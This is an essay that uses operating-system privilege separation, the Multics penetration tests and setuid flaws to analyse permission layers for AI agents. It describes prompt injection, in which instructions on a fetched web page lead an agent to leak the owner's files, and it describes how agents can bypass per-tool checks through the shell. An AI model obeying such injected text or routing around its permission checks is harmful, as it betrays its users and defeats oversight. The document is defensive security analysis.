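# What operating system privilege separation failures suggest about AI agent permission layers

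## What privilege separation is and what an agent permission layer does

Privilege separation divides a computer system into parts that each hold only some of the system's authority, so that a fault in one part does not give an attacker the rest. Operating systems, which run other programs and manage a machine's files, memory and devices, have relied on it since the 1960s. It serves a broader rule called least privilege, which gives a program only the authority its task needs. For example, a word processor needs to open documents but not to rewrite the machine's password file, so a well-run machine prevents it from changing that file.

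AI agents raise the same problem. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools, which may write files, run commands or send email. Each action begins as a tool call, a structured request that the model produces as text. An agent permission layer is software between the model and its tools that decides which tool calls may run. Some authors call it a permission kernel, after the innermost part of an operating system. Whether the name fits depends on how the permission layer and the operating system each handle a single action.

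### One file write, from program to disk

*Mechanism*, a chapter of Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau's operating systems textbook (2019), points out that if programs could command the disk directly, any program could read or write all of it, and file permissions would be useless. Processors therefore have two modes. In user mode, where ordinary programs run, the hardware blocks certain instructions, including those that control the disk. A program that tries one causes an exception, and the operating system will probably kill it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, where every instruction works.

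A program in user mode gets privileged work done by making a system call, which requests one of the few hundred services the kernel offers. A text editor saving notes, for example, first calls open() with the file's name and the access it needs. The kernel checks the request against the file's permission bits, which record what the owner, members of a group and everyone else may do. If the bits allow it, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file in later calls. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2021), in *Interlude*, class the descriptor as a capability, meaning a reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The editor cannot forge one, because the number is only an index into a table that the kernel keeps for that program. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)* page, the descriptor keeps referring to the same file even if someone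 later removes the file's name or points that name at a different file.

The editor next calls write(), passing the descriptor, the memory address of the text and its length. The library code behind the call puts these in agreed places, along with a number identifying the service, and executes a trap instruction, which switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps into the kernel in one step. The editor can't choose where the jump lands, because the kernel set the destinations when the machine started, in a table whose location only kernel-mode code can change. If a program could choose the destination, it could skip a permission check by jumping to the instruction just after it.

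The kernel then checks what the editor passed in. The Linux manual's *write(2)* page lists one error for a descriptor that is not open for writing and another for text that lies outside the program's own memory. Without the memory check, a program could have the kernel copy the kernel's own memory, which usually includes every other program's data, into a file and read it there. If the kernel finds no problem, it accepts the text, reports how many bytes it took and returns the processor to user mode. The kernel often holds the notes in memory for some seconds before writing them to disk, so a program that has to ensure they are on the disk must also call fsync().

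None of this protection depends on the editor behaving well. By contrast, the first Macintosh systems and the Xerox Alto relied on each program to hand back the processor voluntarily, and when one got stuck in a loop, the user had to restart the machine. A hardware timer that returns control to the kernel at intervals removed that dependence. The kernel can check whether the editor may write to this file, but not whether the notes are accurate or whether the user meant to save them.

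### One tool call, from request to result

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The program around it, the harness, builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces this process using the example of a user who asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

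The harness first assembles the input from the user's message, the session history, stored notes such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools, here a weather service and a spreadsheet writer. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex adds items such as the folders it may write to, instructions on when to ask the user for permission, and the current working directory. Each item has a role, such as "developer" or "user", which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The model receives all the items as one sequence.

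The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, in this case the name of the weather tool with a place and dates. Before the tool runs, the permission layer checks the call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write allow rules, which let a tool run without approval, ask rules, which make the harness stop for confirmation, and deny rules, which block the tool. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match, so a broad allow rule cannot override a deny rule. Users can also install hooks, small programs that inspect a call before the harness checks the rules. A hook can block a call, but if it approves one, the harness still applies the deny and ask rules. Deny rules apply even in bypassPermissions, Claude Code's most permissive mode.

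If the permission layer allows the call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the model's input and queries the model again. The model can then request the spreadsheet write, which the permission layer also checks. When the spreadsheet tool runs, it makes its own open() and write() calls, and the kernel checks those. The harness also adds refusals to the model's input. When a user of Claude Code declines a call and adds a comment, the harness passes the comment to the model as the reason, and the model continues. If the user doesn't comment, the harness stops the turn. Otherwise the loop runs until the model answers without a tool call or reaches a step limit. According to Bolin, a single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

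A tool call is much like a system call. In both, a less trusted party requests a listed service by name and a more trusted one decides whether to grant it. But a system call returns a number, either a count of bytes or an error code, while a tool call typically returns text, which is added to the same input as the user's request. A web page that the agent fetched for weather data may contain an instruction, and the model may obey it. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in the material it reads, against the wishes of its user or developer.

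Agent tools also differ from system calls in how much each one covers. Pirch and colleagues observe that almost every attempt to read stored data on a Unix-like system goes through one call, read(). But an agent can read a file with any of several tools. A tool that runs shell commands covers the most, since one approved call can start nearly any program on the machine.

There is no hardware boundary inside the agent either. The harness and its tools normally run as ordinary user-mode programs, with all the authority of the person who started them. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) compares this to running at ring 0, the processor's most privileged level. The comparison is fair within the user's own account but not literally true, since the kernel still keeps the agent out of other users' private files. Approval prompts and other external limits narrow what the agent can do, but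 they don't assign a lower privilege level to actions that began with a stranger's web page.

### Where a check can sit

A developer can implement a rule such as "do not write outside the project folder" by stating it in the prompt, building it into a single tool, having the harness or the host machine's kernel enforce it, or leaving the decision to a human.

Prompt text is the easiest option to implement and the weakest. It helps somewhat because a model given a rule will make fewer calls that break it. But the rule works only if the model follows it, and Pirch and colleagues note that later text in the input can override it. Anthropic likewise says that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Li and colleagues audit prompt rules against an old standard, the reference monitor, which must check every access, be protected from bypass or alteration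 by the things it governs, and be small enough to verify. They find that prompt rules meet none of these conditions.

A check inside one tool is enforced by code, so the model cannot override it through argument, but the check covers only that tool. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont warns that the agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through the shell and any programs the shell starts. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Li and colleagues confirmed this gap by experiment in three coding agents.

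The harness is better placed because it receives every tool call before the call runs. But it receives only a name and some arguments, which can reveal little. If a command runs a script, the harness receives the script's name but no information about what the script will do. Permissions are even harder to set for agents that operate a web browser by clicks and keystrokes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the account. A rule about clicks cannot sensibly express this limit. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of permissions changes. A phone app does a fixed set of things,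 so its developer can decide its permissions before anyone installs it, whereas the permissions an agent needs depend on the task in each request.

The host's kernel can confine the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that applies to a program and any programs it starts. The kernel doesn't need to interpret the command, because it blocks a forbidden write whichever tool or script attempts it. Coverage again depends on what the developer put inside the sandbox. Bolin writes that Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. A sandbox restricts actions regardless of their purpose, so an agent allowed to write to the project folder can also ruin the project.

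A human can judge the purpose of a request, which none of the other checks can do reliably, but reviewing requests takes attention. Pirch and colleagues expect users to tire of approving requests and to grant too much, and Christodorescu and colleagues object that confirming every page visit would burden people who may lack the expertise or patience to decide. Deployed agents combine several of these checks. A lecture at the University of Texas at Austin distinguishes what the agent can touch, which the operating system should enforce, from when the agent must ask, which the approval rules determine.

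### Three places for the model

The lessons that carry over from operating systems depend on the role the model plays in the analogy. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user, the agent's runtime (the harness) as the kernel, and the tools as system calls. They reason that an operating system has to stay secure even when its users fall for phishing or install malicious programs, and they likewise assume that an attacker can make the model output anything. Security then has to rely on the runtime, and on no action being able to bypass it, rather than on the model behaving well. They surveyed open-source assistants that run on users' own machines, and in many of them the runtime and the tools share a single zone of trust, so no boundary protects the supposed kernel.

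The analogy is imperfect because an operating system treats a user's commands as authorized if they stay within the user's rights, while a model acts on someone else's behalf. If the policy permits email, an injected instruction can lead the model to mail out the owner's private document even though the runtime enforces the policy correctly.

Li and colleagues compare the model and its input to a processor, and the rest of the agent to an operating system. A processor executes instructions without checking who wrote them, so safety has to come from what surrounds it. The researchers looked in current agents for 116 mechanisms listed in standard operating systems textbooks and found no counterpart for 65. Starting from textbooks turned up gaps that a list of known attacks would miss, such as the lack of a trusted clock. An agent gets the date from text, and a tool can supply a false one.

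Li and colleagues also suggest that the gaps exist because operating system designers developed protections against programs that might be hostile, while agent builders treated the model as a cooperative component, much as the early Macintosh treated its programs. The weak point of the comparison is that a model, unlike a real processor, neither follows instructions exactly nor enforces user mode itself. Li and colleagues leave the model's internal properties out of their study.

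Christodorescu and colleagues see those properties as the central difficulty. They regard the model as part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. In an operating system, that base consists of hardware and code that behave predictably. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory as data and will then never execute its contents as instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine building a defense on a version of that feature that works only with some probability. Training a model never to do a certain thing provides only this probabilistic kind of guarantee. Refusing 99 percent of bad requests might be tolerable if failures came at random, but an attacker can search for the inputs that fall in the other 1 percent. The researchers recommend correcting the model's decisions with deterministic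 information from outside it, and they doubt that anyone can build a provable defense on the model alone.

| Work | The model is | The rest of the agent is | What to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirch and colleagues | An untrusted user | The kernel (runtime) and system calls (tools) | Actions that get around the runtime's checks |
| Li and colleagues | The processor | The operating system | Protections that the agent never had |
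| Christodorescu and colleagues | Part of the trusted computing base | A place for deterministic checks on the model | Defenses that hold only most of the time |

These placements are more compatible than they seem, because a trusted computing base is always defined relative to a particular policy. Suppose a sandbox confines the weather agent to one folder. The policy "write nowhere else" holds whatever the model outputs, so for that policy the model is an untrusted user. But the sandbox can't enforce the policy "enter the real forecast, not figures planted on a web page". If nothing else checks the figures, the model is part of the trusted computing base for that policy, even if the designers didn't intend it.

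## 1965 to 1985: protection rings and the security tests of Multics

Most operating systems today use two levels of privilege, user mode and kernel mode. Multics had eight. MIT developed it from 1965 with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories. The designers wanted a "computer utility", a large machine that many customers could share without having to trust one another. On Multicians, a website about the system's history, one of the developers recalls that in the mid-1960s anyone who could run a program on a shared computer could take over the whole machine. The team made preventing this a central goal, and between 1972 and 1974 the US Air Force tested whether they had succeeded.

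### Rings, brackets and gates

Multics divided memory into segments, each holding a program or some data. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) explains how the system controlled access to them. Every program ran in a ring numbered 0 to 7. Ring 0 had the most authority, and each ring further out had only some of the authority of the ring inside it. The core of the supervisor (the Multics term for the kernel) ran in ring 0, and less critical services such as accounting ran in ring 1. Ordinary user programs ran in ring 4. Users could put programs that guarded their own data in rings 2 and 3, and could try out a borrowed program in ring 5, where it could reach only the segments they chose. Programs in rings 6 and 7 could not call the supervisor.

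Each segment had an access control list of the people who could use it. When a user's program first asked for a segment, the supervisor looked up the user's entry and copied its contents into a descriptor, which the processor checked at every reference. The descriptor held three flags, for reading, writing and executing, and three ring numbers, R1, R2 and R3, in ascending order. If the matching flag was on, programs in rings 0 to R1 could write to the segment, those in rings 0 to R2 could read it, and those in rings R1 to R2 could execute it. These ranges were called the segment's brackets. Programs in rings R2+1 to R3 could use the segment only by calling it at a gate, an entry point that the segment's author had chosen.

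For a program segment with R1 = 2, R2 = 3, R3 = 5 and all three flags on, the rules work out as follows.

| Caller's ring | Write | Read | What happens on a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes | The supervisor steps in and moves execution out to ring 2 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | The segment runs in ring 2 |
| 3 | No | Yes | The segment runs in ring 3 |
| 4 or 5 | No | No | The call must enter at a gate, and the segment runs in ring 3 |
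| 6 or 7 | No | No | The processor refuses |

Suppose this segment is a program that logs every request to see a salary file, and only rings 0 to 3 may read the file. A colleague's program in ring 4 cannot open the file, but it can call the logging program, which runs in ring 3 and can read it. The call must enter at a gate, so the colleague's program cannot skip the instructions that write the log. The lower limit on execution, ring 2 here, prevents the logging program from accidentally running with more authority than its author intended.

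Rings protect in only one direction. The logging program is safe from its callers, but a caller in ring 4 has no protection from a malicious program in ring 3. Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledged that rings could not protect two programs from each other. They accepted this limitation because a strict ordering was cheap to build into a processor and simple enough for a designer to understand completely.

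### Why the inner ring must check its arguments

A gate controls where a call enters but not what arguments the caller passes. Suppose a program in ring 4 asks a ring 0 procedure to store a result at the address of a supervisor table that only ring 0 may write. If the processor checks only the ring now executing, which is ring 0, it allows the write even though the caller has no permission to change the table.

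Schroeder and Saltzer's solution was to attach a ring number to every pointer. Before following one, the processor computes an effective ring:

effective ring = max(current ring, ring number in the pointer)

In the example this is max(0, 4) = 4. The table's write bracket ends at 0, so the processor refuses the write even though ring 0 code is making it. If the pointer leads to a second address stored in memory, the maximum also includes the ring number stored with that address and the R1 of the segment that holds it. If programs in ring 5 could write to that segment, the processor checks the access as if ring 5 had requested it, because a ring 5 program might have changed the address. Each access gets only the authority of the least privileged ring that could have influenced it.

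The first Multics machine, the Honeywell 645, had no hardware support for rings. Software imitated them by keeping a separate table of descriptors for each ring, and every crossing between rings went through the supervisor. This was slow, so the developers used rings sparingly. At first they had two supervisor rings and one user ring, and for a time they merged the two supervisor rings. The slow crossings also led them to put more code in ring 0 than needed protection. For example, the whole package that ran users' typewriter terminals had full privilege, although only two of its functions needed protection. The 645's successor, the Honeywell 6180, implemented rings in hardware.

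### Three requirements and eight principles

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. At the time it reserved whole machines for the most secret material on them and cleared every user to that level. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of an expert panel on the problem. The panel's main concern was the malicious user, who has a legitimate account and can write any program. Against such a user, Anderson proposed the reference monitor, the standard that Li and colleagues later applied to prompt rules. He explained each of its three requirements:

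1. No one can tamper with it, because otherwise its checks are worthless.
2. It runs on every reference to data, programs or devices. Any program exempt from it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.
3. It is small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise no one can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these to GCOS III, the operating system of another Honeywell computer. The computer's hardware confined each program to its own area of memory but suspended this check while the supervisor worked on a program's behalf. The supervisor therefore counted as part of the mechanism, and together with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze. Anderson also doubted the value of "tiger teams", experts hired to break into a system. No team had yet failed to break in, he wrote,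 but a failure would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, took a less formal approach. Since no one knew how to build a large system without flaws, they offered eight principles drawn from experience:

- **Economy of mechanism:** keep the design small and simple enough to inspect line by line.
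- **Fail-safe defaults:** refuse access unless something explicitly grants it.
- **Complete mediation:** check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
- **Open design:** depend on secret keys or passwords, never on a secret design.
- **Separation of privilege:** where feasible, require two separately held keys.
- **Least privilege:** give each program and user only the authority the job needs.
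- **Least common mechanism:** minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- **Psychological acceptability:** make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly out of habit.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their design principles "serve best as warnings", since a violation marks a place that needs careful review. They were more skeptical of recording break-ins reliably instead of preventing them, because a clever attacker could undo the stored record. Two Air Force officers had already done this on Multics.

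### The Air Force breaks in

The Air Force was considering Multics for its Data Services Center in the Pentagon and had proposed a project to strengthen the system's security. Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. Two officers, Major Roger Schell and Second Lieutenant Paul Karger, set out to show that it was not, with help from the research organization MITRE, according to Multicians. Both had helped develop Multics as students at MIT. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 report with a commentary.

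They worked as they thought a foreign agent would. They bought computer time on MIT's machine, where any user could read the Multics source code, and used no privileged account there. They first debugged each attack on an Air Force machine at the Rome Air Development Center, since a crash at MIT might give them away. They aimed to find one flaw in the hardware, one in the software and one in the operating procedures.

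To test the hardware, they ran a program that tried to violate the processor's protections about once a minute, for a total of 1,100 hours. No component failed, but the program exposed a design error that made the processor skip the permission check during one unusual sequence of instructions. Honeywell told them informally that its engineers had introduced the error in a modification at MIT and then made the same change at every other site.

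The software flaws that Karger and Schell found in the 645 had three causes. One was in the code that validated arguments. This code followed the caller's pointer and confirmed that the caller was allowed to use the location. The ring 0 procedure then followed the pointer again to do its work. But one type of pointer advanced each time a program followed it, so the supervisor checked one location and wrote to another. MIT banned that type of pointer, but Karger and Schell thought the ban fixed only that case, not argument validation in general.

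Another flaw came from a change made for speed. The original design kept modules that needed privileged instructions in ring 0. Because crossing rings was slow, the developers moved one of these modules, which reported errors to user programs, into the user's ring and left its privileges in place. Its entry check was adequate for careless callers inside ring 0 but not for hostile ones, and the module trusted an address that the caller could set. Someone had proposed a special audit of privileged code in the user's ring, but no one carried it out.

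The remaining software flaw was an outdated assumption. Code throughout ring 0 relied on one register always pointing to a valid work area, because only privileged code could change the register. The developers later let ordinary programs change it too, to help people writing programming languages. They started searching for code that depended on the old rule but never finished.

In each of these failures, someone had broken a rule of the Multics design because they were careless, wanted more speed or overlooked a case. Karger and Schell did not blame the design itself.

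The 6180's hardware removed these flaws, but the testers found others in a brief look at the new machine. The easiest took less than five hours to find, confirm and exploit. Honeywell had merged the separate descriptor tables into one, which left ordinary users a second, unrestricted route to a gate reserved for administrators. In September 1973 the testers demonstrated the flaw by making an unauthorized message appear on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell did not find the cause until March 1974.

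The testers could also use their control of the supervisor to defeat the procedures meant to catch intruders. Multics kept each user's identity in protected memory. The testers could change that entry to act as anyone, including the security officer, while the list of logged-in users still showed their real names. They copied the password file, and a colleague showed how to reverse its encryption. The developer who had written the password code recalls on the Multicians website that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper.

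Multics recorded when anyone last changed a segment, and the staff who maintained its program libraries regularly checked these dates for unauthorized changes. The testers altered a library program and then hid the change by resetting its date with a supervisor routine intended for restoring backups. Karger and Schell concluded that audits and passwords were only "security blankets" while the underlying controls did not work.

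The altered program contained a trap door, a hidden entry that gave the testers access to any word in ring 0. It opened only for a 72-bit key, so normal use and testing would almost never trigger it. After the officers briefed Honeywell in the spring of 1973, the company recompiled the program so that the trap door would not reach other customers.

They then planted a second one in the 6180 version under development at MIT. It was harmless as written, though changing one instruction would have activated it. Honeywell shipped it to customers, and the officers confirmed that it had arrived at the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, but no one found it until about a year later, when an odd error code turned up during an intensive security audit at General Motors.

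The report also described a trap door hidden in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. Such a trap door could insert itself into every new copy of the system and the compiler without appearing in any source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, later built one and credited the idea to an Air Force document, which Karger and Schell identify as their report.

The testers estimated that the attacks on the 645 had taken no more than 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, excluding the hardware testing program and the work on the password encryption. They already knew the system, but they judged that a recent computer science graduate with nine months of Multics programming experience could have done the same.

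### What came of the verdict

Karger and Schell concluded in 1974 that Multics was not secure, although its design was much better than its competitors'. With improvements, it could serve a group in which everyone had at least a Secret clearance. They considered restructuring "essential" for a system open to hostile users. The new version would need a security kernel, a small core that contained all the access controls and that people could verify as correct.

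Multics got the hardware argument checks in the 6180. Schroeder and Saltzer presented their design in October 1971, and the Air Force testers found the flaw in argument validation in February 1973. The break-in therefore can't have prompted the design, although the Multicians website credits it with prompting the checks. It may still have strengthened the case for the hardware.

Honeywell also agreed to the security improvements it had first declined, and shipped them to every customer. They added classification labels to segments and running programs. In 1985 the US government's National Computer Security Center rated Multics B2, two steps below the top class, A1. Margulies (1984) had told his fellow developers in *A B2 Security Evaluation for Multics* that Honeywell would have to make further changes to qualify. Another Multics Technical Bulletin lists a requirement for proof that the vendor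 controlled all changes to its source code and compiled programs. That requirement addressed the route by which the trap door had reached the Pentagon.

Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force began designing a security kernel for Multics, but it was never finished. In August 1976 the Air Force ordered an end to its computer security work, including this project. Karger and Schell write that the work had been successful and inexpensive.

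By 2002 they believed that security had become worse. Mainstream systems had weaker protection than Multics but were connected to the internet, a far more hostile setting than the one for which they had judged Multics suitable. To warn about complexity, they compared sizes. The 1973 Multics supervisor took up about 628K bytes, and SELinux, a set of access controls that the National Security Agency developed for Linux, an estimated 1767K with its example policy. That is about 2.8 times as much, without counting the Linux kernel itself.

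They called the numbers "quite inexact", and the comparison is uneven because it sets a whole supervisor against one module and its rules. But including the Linux kernel would widen the gap. Even Multics was too big for Anderson's third requirement. UC Riverside's *Multics* (2025), a set of lecture slides, puts it at about 54,000 lines of code, too many to verify formally. The first general-purpose kernel to be proved correct, in 2009, was much smaller.

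The developers' account is more favorable. According to Multicians, the 6180 moved crucial protections from software into hardware, the team found and fixed many bugs, and no one ever found a back door in a 6180. The last claim is wrong. Karger and Schell planted one, and they cite a page on the same website that describes its discovery. The developers did acknowledge weaknesses, and Saltzer's *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* ends its description of the system with a list of known ones. Cryptosmith's *Multics was flawless?* (2013) recalls that people considered Multics secure but didn't assume it would never need patching.

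Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics flaws, which strongly supports the developers. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data, which often lets an attacker take control. Multics had two protections that worked even when a programmer was careless. Its main programming language gave every string a maximum length, and its processor would not execute data as instructions.

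The two accounts mostly differ over which attackers a system has to withstand. The testers themselves judged an improved Multics good enough for use among cleared users. Their pessimism about skilled and hostile users has better support, because they found new flaws in the 6180 about as easily as they had found the old ones. Their proposed remedy, a security kernel, has less support, because the Air Force stopped the kernel project before anyone could attack the result, and GEMSOS, one of the systems they cite as proof that security kernels work, was partly Schell's own design. Their search wasn't exhaustive, so it can't show how many flaws remained by the time of the B2 rating.

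Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, argues that later systems did not need eight rings because two privilege levels and ordinary memory protection are enough. He also argues that Multics lost to cheaper, decentralized computers for economic reasons. His best example is KeyKOS, which he credits with comparable security on commodity microprocessors. He also cites the Gemini project, but Karger and Schell name its system, GEMSOS, as one of the few that used the segment protections he considers unnecessary. Shapiro still agrees with them that Unix and Windows failed to preserve or replace what had made Multics secure.

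The Multics record suggests that an agent permission layer with sound rules will still fail where its developers make exceptions for speed, or where trusted code uses its own authority to act on a value the model supplied. It also suggests that a few weeks of skilled testing will find such failures, but that a test that finds none is only weak evidence that the layer is secure.

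## From 1973: setuid programs and the confused deputy

After Bell Telephone Laboratories left the Multics project, some of its researchers wrote Unix, a much smaller system with no rings beyond user mode and kernel mode. Unix users still had to do a few things that required privilege, such as changing their own passwords. Dennis Ritchie solved this by giving the privilege to a program instead of the person. He invented the setuid bit, a mark on a program's file that makes the program run with the authority of the file's owner, whoever starts it. Bell Laboratories filed a patent application for it in 1973. Linux and macOS still use setuid programs, and researchers still find flaws in them that resemble those of the 1980s.

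### How a user changes a password

Unix identifies each user by a number, the user ID. Root, the administrator's account, has ID 0 and can access everything. Suppose Alice has ID 100 and wants a new password. On a traditional Unix system, passwords are in a file that only root may change, because anyone who could write to it could reset everybody's password. Alice therefore runs passwd, a setuid program that root owns. *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* (Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner, 2008) lists passwd among many standard utilities that work this way.

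A running program, or process, has three user IDs. The real ID records who started it. The kernel uses the effective ID for most access decisions. The saved ID holds an earlier value that the process can switch back to. A new program normally inherits all three from the program that started it, but when Alice starts passwd, its setuid bit causes the kernel to set the effective and saved IDs to root's. The real ID is still Alice's, 100, so passwd can use it to determine whose password to change.

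Under least privilege, passwd should use root's authority only while it writes to the file. In a careful version of the program, the IDs would change as follows.

| Moment | Real | Effective | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice types the command | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| passwd starts | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| It sets root's authority aside while it questions Alice | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| It takes the authority back to write her new password | 100 | 0 | 0 |
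| It gives the authority up for good | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The caller of a setuid program, like the caller of a Multics gate, can't choose where execution begins. But passwd needs to edit only one file, and it runs with root's ID, so only its own code prevents it from deleting every other file on the machine.

### What goes wrong in setuid programs

A setuid program inherits more from its caller than the words typed on the command line. In *How To Write a Setuid Program*, Bishop (1987) warned about environment variables, named values that each program passes to the programs it starts. One variable lists the directories to search for commands. If a setuid program runs a command by its short name, a caller who has changed the list can make a different program run with root's authority. Setting a safe list did not fully solve the problem, because another variable controlled which characters the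 shell (the program that interprets commands) treated as word separators. By changing it, a caller could make the shell read one command as another. Bishop advised programmers to give each command's full path and to reset such variables.

Programs also inherit open files from the program that starts them. If a setuid program opens a secret file and then starts a second program without closing the file, the second program can read it even if it runs with only the caller's authority.

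Other failures came from programs that kept their privilege too long. At one site the games were setuid to root, and some let players start a shell, which also ran as root. Bishop recommended creating a separate "games" account to own such programs, so that a player who broke out of a game could damage only the games. Programmers often left the privilege in place without noticing, because common library routines start other programs without first resetting the user IDs.

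Some bugs are serious only because the program is privileged. A buffer overflow in a text editor gives the person running it no new access, but in a program setuid to root it can give that person control of the whole machine. Normally helpful behavior can also become dangerous. Early versions of su, a command for switching accounts, made the user root if they could not open the password file. The programmer had assumed that the system must be badly broken and that someone would have to repair it. This violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Bishop advised that a setuid program should stop when something unexpected happens, although programmers usually try to make software recover.

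Bishop also described a scheduling service that ran each stored command file with the authority of the file's owner, on the assumption that the owner had requested it. Anyone who could alter another person's file in the right directory could run commands as that person. He proposed recording each request in a protected log and checking the files against it. A program that closed a temporary file and reopened it later had a related weakness, a check-to-use race, because someone could replace the file in between.

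### Mapping the user ID calls

Even programmers who meant to give up privilege often failed, because the system calls for doing so were confusing. In early Unix, a process that gave up root could not get it back. System V, a commercial Unix, solved this by adding a saved ID, while the Berkeley version let a process swap its real and effective IDs. Each later borrowed the other's calls but gave them different rules. The POSIX standard, intended to make Unix systems compatible, let each system define which processes had the "appropriate privileges" to change every ID at once.

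In *Setuid Demystified* (2002), Chen, Wagner and Dean worked out how the system calls that set a process's user IDs behaved in Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD. They treated each combination of real, effective and saved IDs as a state, and each call as a possible move from one state to another. A Linux ID is a 32-bit number, so there are (2³²)³ = 2⁹⁶ combinations, far too many to test. But in the kernels' source code, these calls only compare IDs with each other or with zero, copy them, or set them to zero, so an ordinary user's ID is treated the same whether it is 100 or 200. For a program that uses only root, whose ID is zero, and one other account, each of the three IDs is either zero or not, which leaves 2³ = 8 states.

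The researchers wrote a program that put a new process into each state, tried the calls with each possible argument and recorded the resulting IDs. It ran in a few seconds and corrected several mistakes in a model they had made by hand.

The setuid() call was the most confusing. In FreeBSD, a successful setuid() changes all three IDs. In Linux and Solaris, it changes all three only if the effective ID is root's, and otherwise changes just the effective ID. It returns the same success code in both cases, so a program that checks the code still can't tell whether it has given up its privilege. Linux and Solaris also, oddly, did not let a process with real ID 100, effective ID 200 and saved ID 100 use setuid() to request 200, the effective ID it already had. FreeBSD allowed that, but refused the same request through a different call, seteuid().

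Some of the official manuals were wrong too. Red Hat's page on changing group IDs said that the kernel checks the caller's effective group, when it checks the effective user. The Linux kernel also keeps a fourth user ID for file access, which was supposed to be root's only if at least one of the other three was. Chen and colleagues also found that one call sometimes failed to update this ID, so a process could remove root from its three main IDs and still have root's access to files. The Linux developers confirmed the bug.

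Two flaws in Sendmail, a widely used mail server, show the practical effects. Version 8.10.1 ran as root when a user submitted mail, and called setuid() to give up root before doing anything risky. But a bug in Linux let the user remove one of the process's capabilities, the units into which Linux divides root's privileges. Without that capability, setuid() changed only the effective ID. The saved ID was still root, so an attacker who took over Sendmail through another bug could regain root privileges.

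The developers later improved the design so that Sendmail no longer needed root. Version 8.12.0 ran with a special group that could write to the mail queue, and tried to give up that group with the equivalent call for group IDs. That call changes all the group IDs only if the process is root. Because Sendmail no longer ran as root, the call left the special group in the saved group ID, and the program failed to give up its remaining privilege.

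Chen and colleagues proposed replacing the calls with three functions, to drop privilege temporarily, drop it permanently and restore it. They also advised programs to check their IDs after every change. Six years later Tsafrir and colleagues, who included Wagner, pointed out that Chen and colleagues had overlooked supplementary groups, the additional groups a user belongs to. They also checked whether the original problem was still common by looking for a new example, and found one in the first program they examined, the mail server Exim. Its developers had assumed that setuid() changes all three IDs, which is true in FreeBSD but not always in Linux. Tsafrir and colleagues published a more complete procedure but, given the earlier mistakes, warned developers not to rely on it until others had reviewed it.

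### Sudo and polkit, 2021 to 2025

Sudo is a setuid program that lets approved users run commands as root. Polkit is a system service that decides whether a less privileged program may ask a more privileged one to do something. It comes with a setuid program, pkexec. Five flaws in sudo and polkit, disclosed from 2021 to 2025, closely resemble those Bishop described.

| Disclosed | Program | Cause | Time unnoticed |
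|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | sudo | Buffer overflow | 9½ years |
| June 2021 | polkit | Unchecked error | 7 years |
| January 2022 | pkexec | Mishandled empty argument list | 12 years, 8 months |
| June 2025 | sudo | Rules for one machine applied on another | 11 years, 9 months |
| June 2025 | sudo | Trust in a directory the caller chose | About 2 years |

According to Qualys' *CVE-2021-3156* (2021), the sudo buffer overflow dated from July 2011 and let any user become root under the default settings. The polkit flaw described in GitHub's *Privilege escalation with polkit* (2021) is more like the old su mistake. Polkit looked up who had made a request and always approved requests from root. GitHub Security Lab traced the flaw to an error value that the code never checked, so a failed lookup could pass as root.

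Qualys disclosed the pkexec flaw in January 2022, although its catalog number is from 2021. Qualys' *PwnKit* (2022) explains that pkexec assumed its caller would supply at least one argument. Without one, it read and wrote past the end of the argument list, into the environment variables stored next to it. Linux removes dangerous variables before a setuid program starts, but this bug let a caller put one back. OpenBSD was safe because its kernel refuses to start any program with an empty argument list, which protected every setuid program on the system from this mistake.

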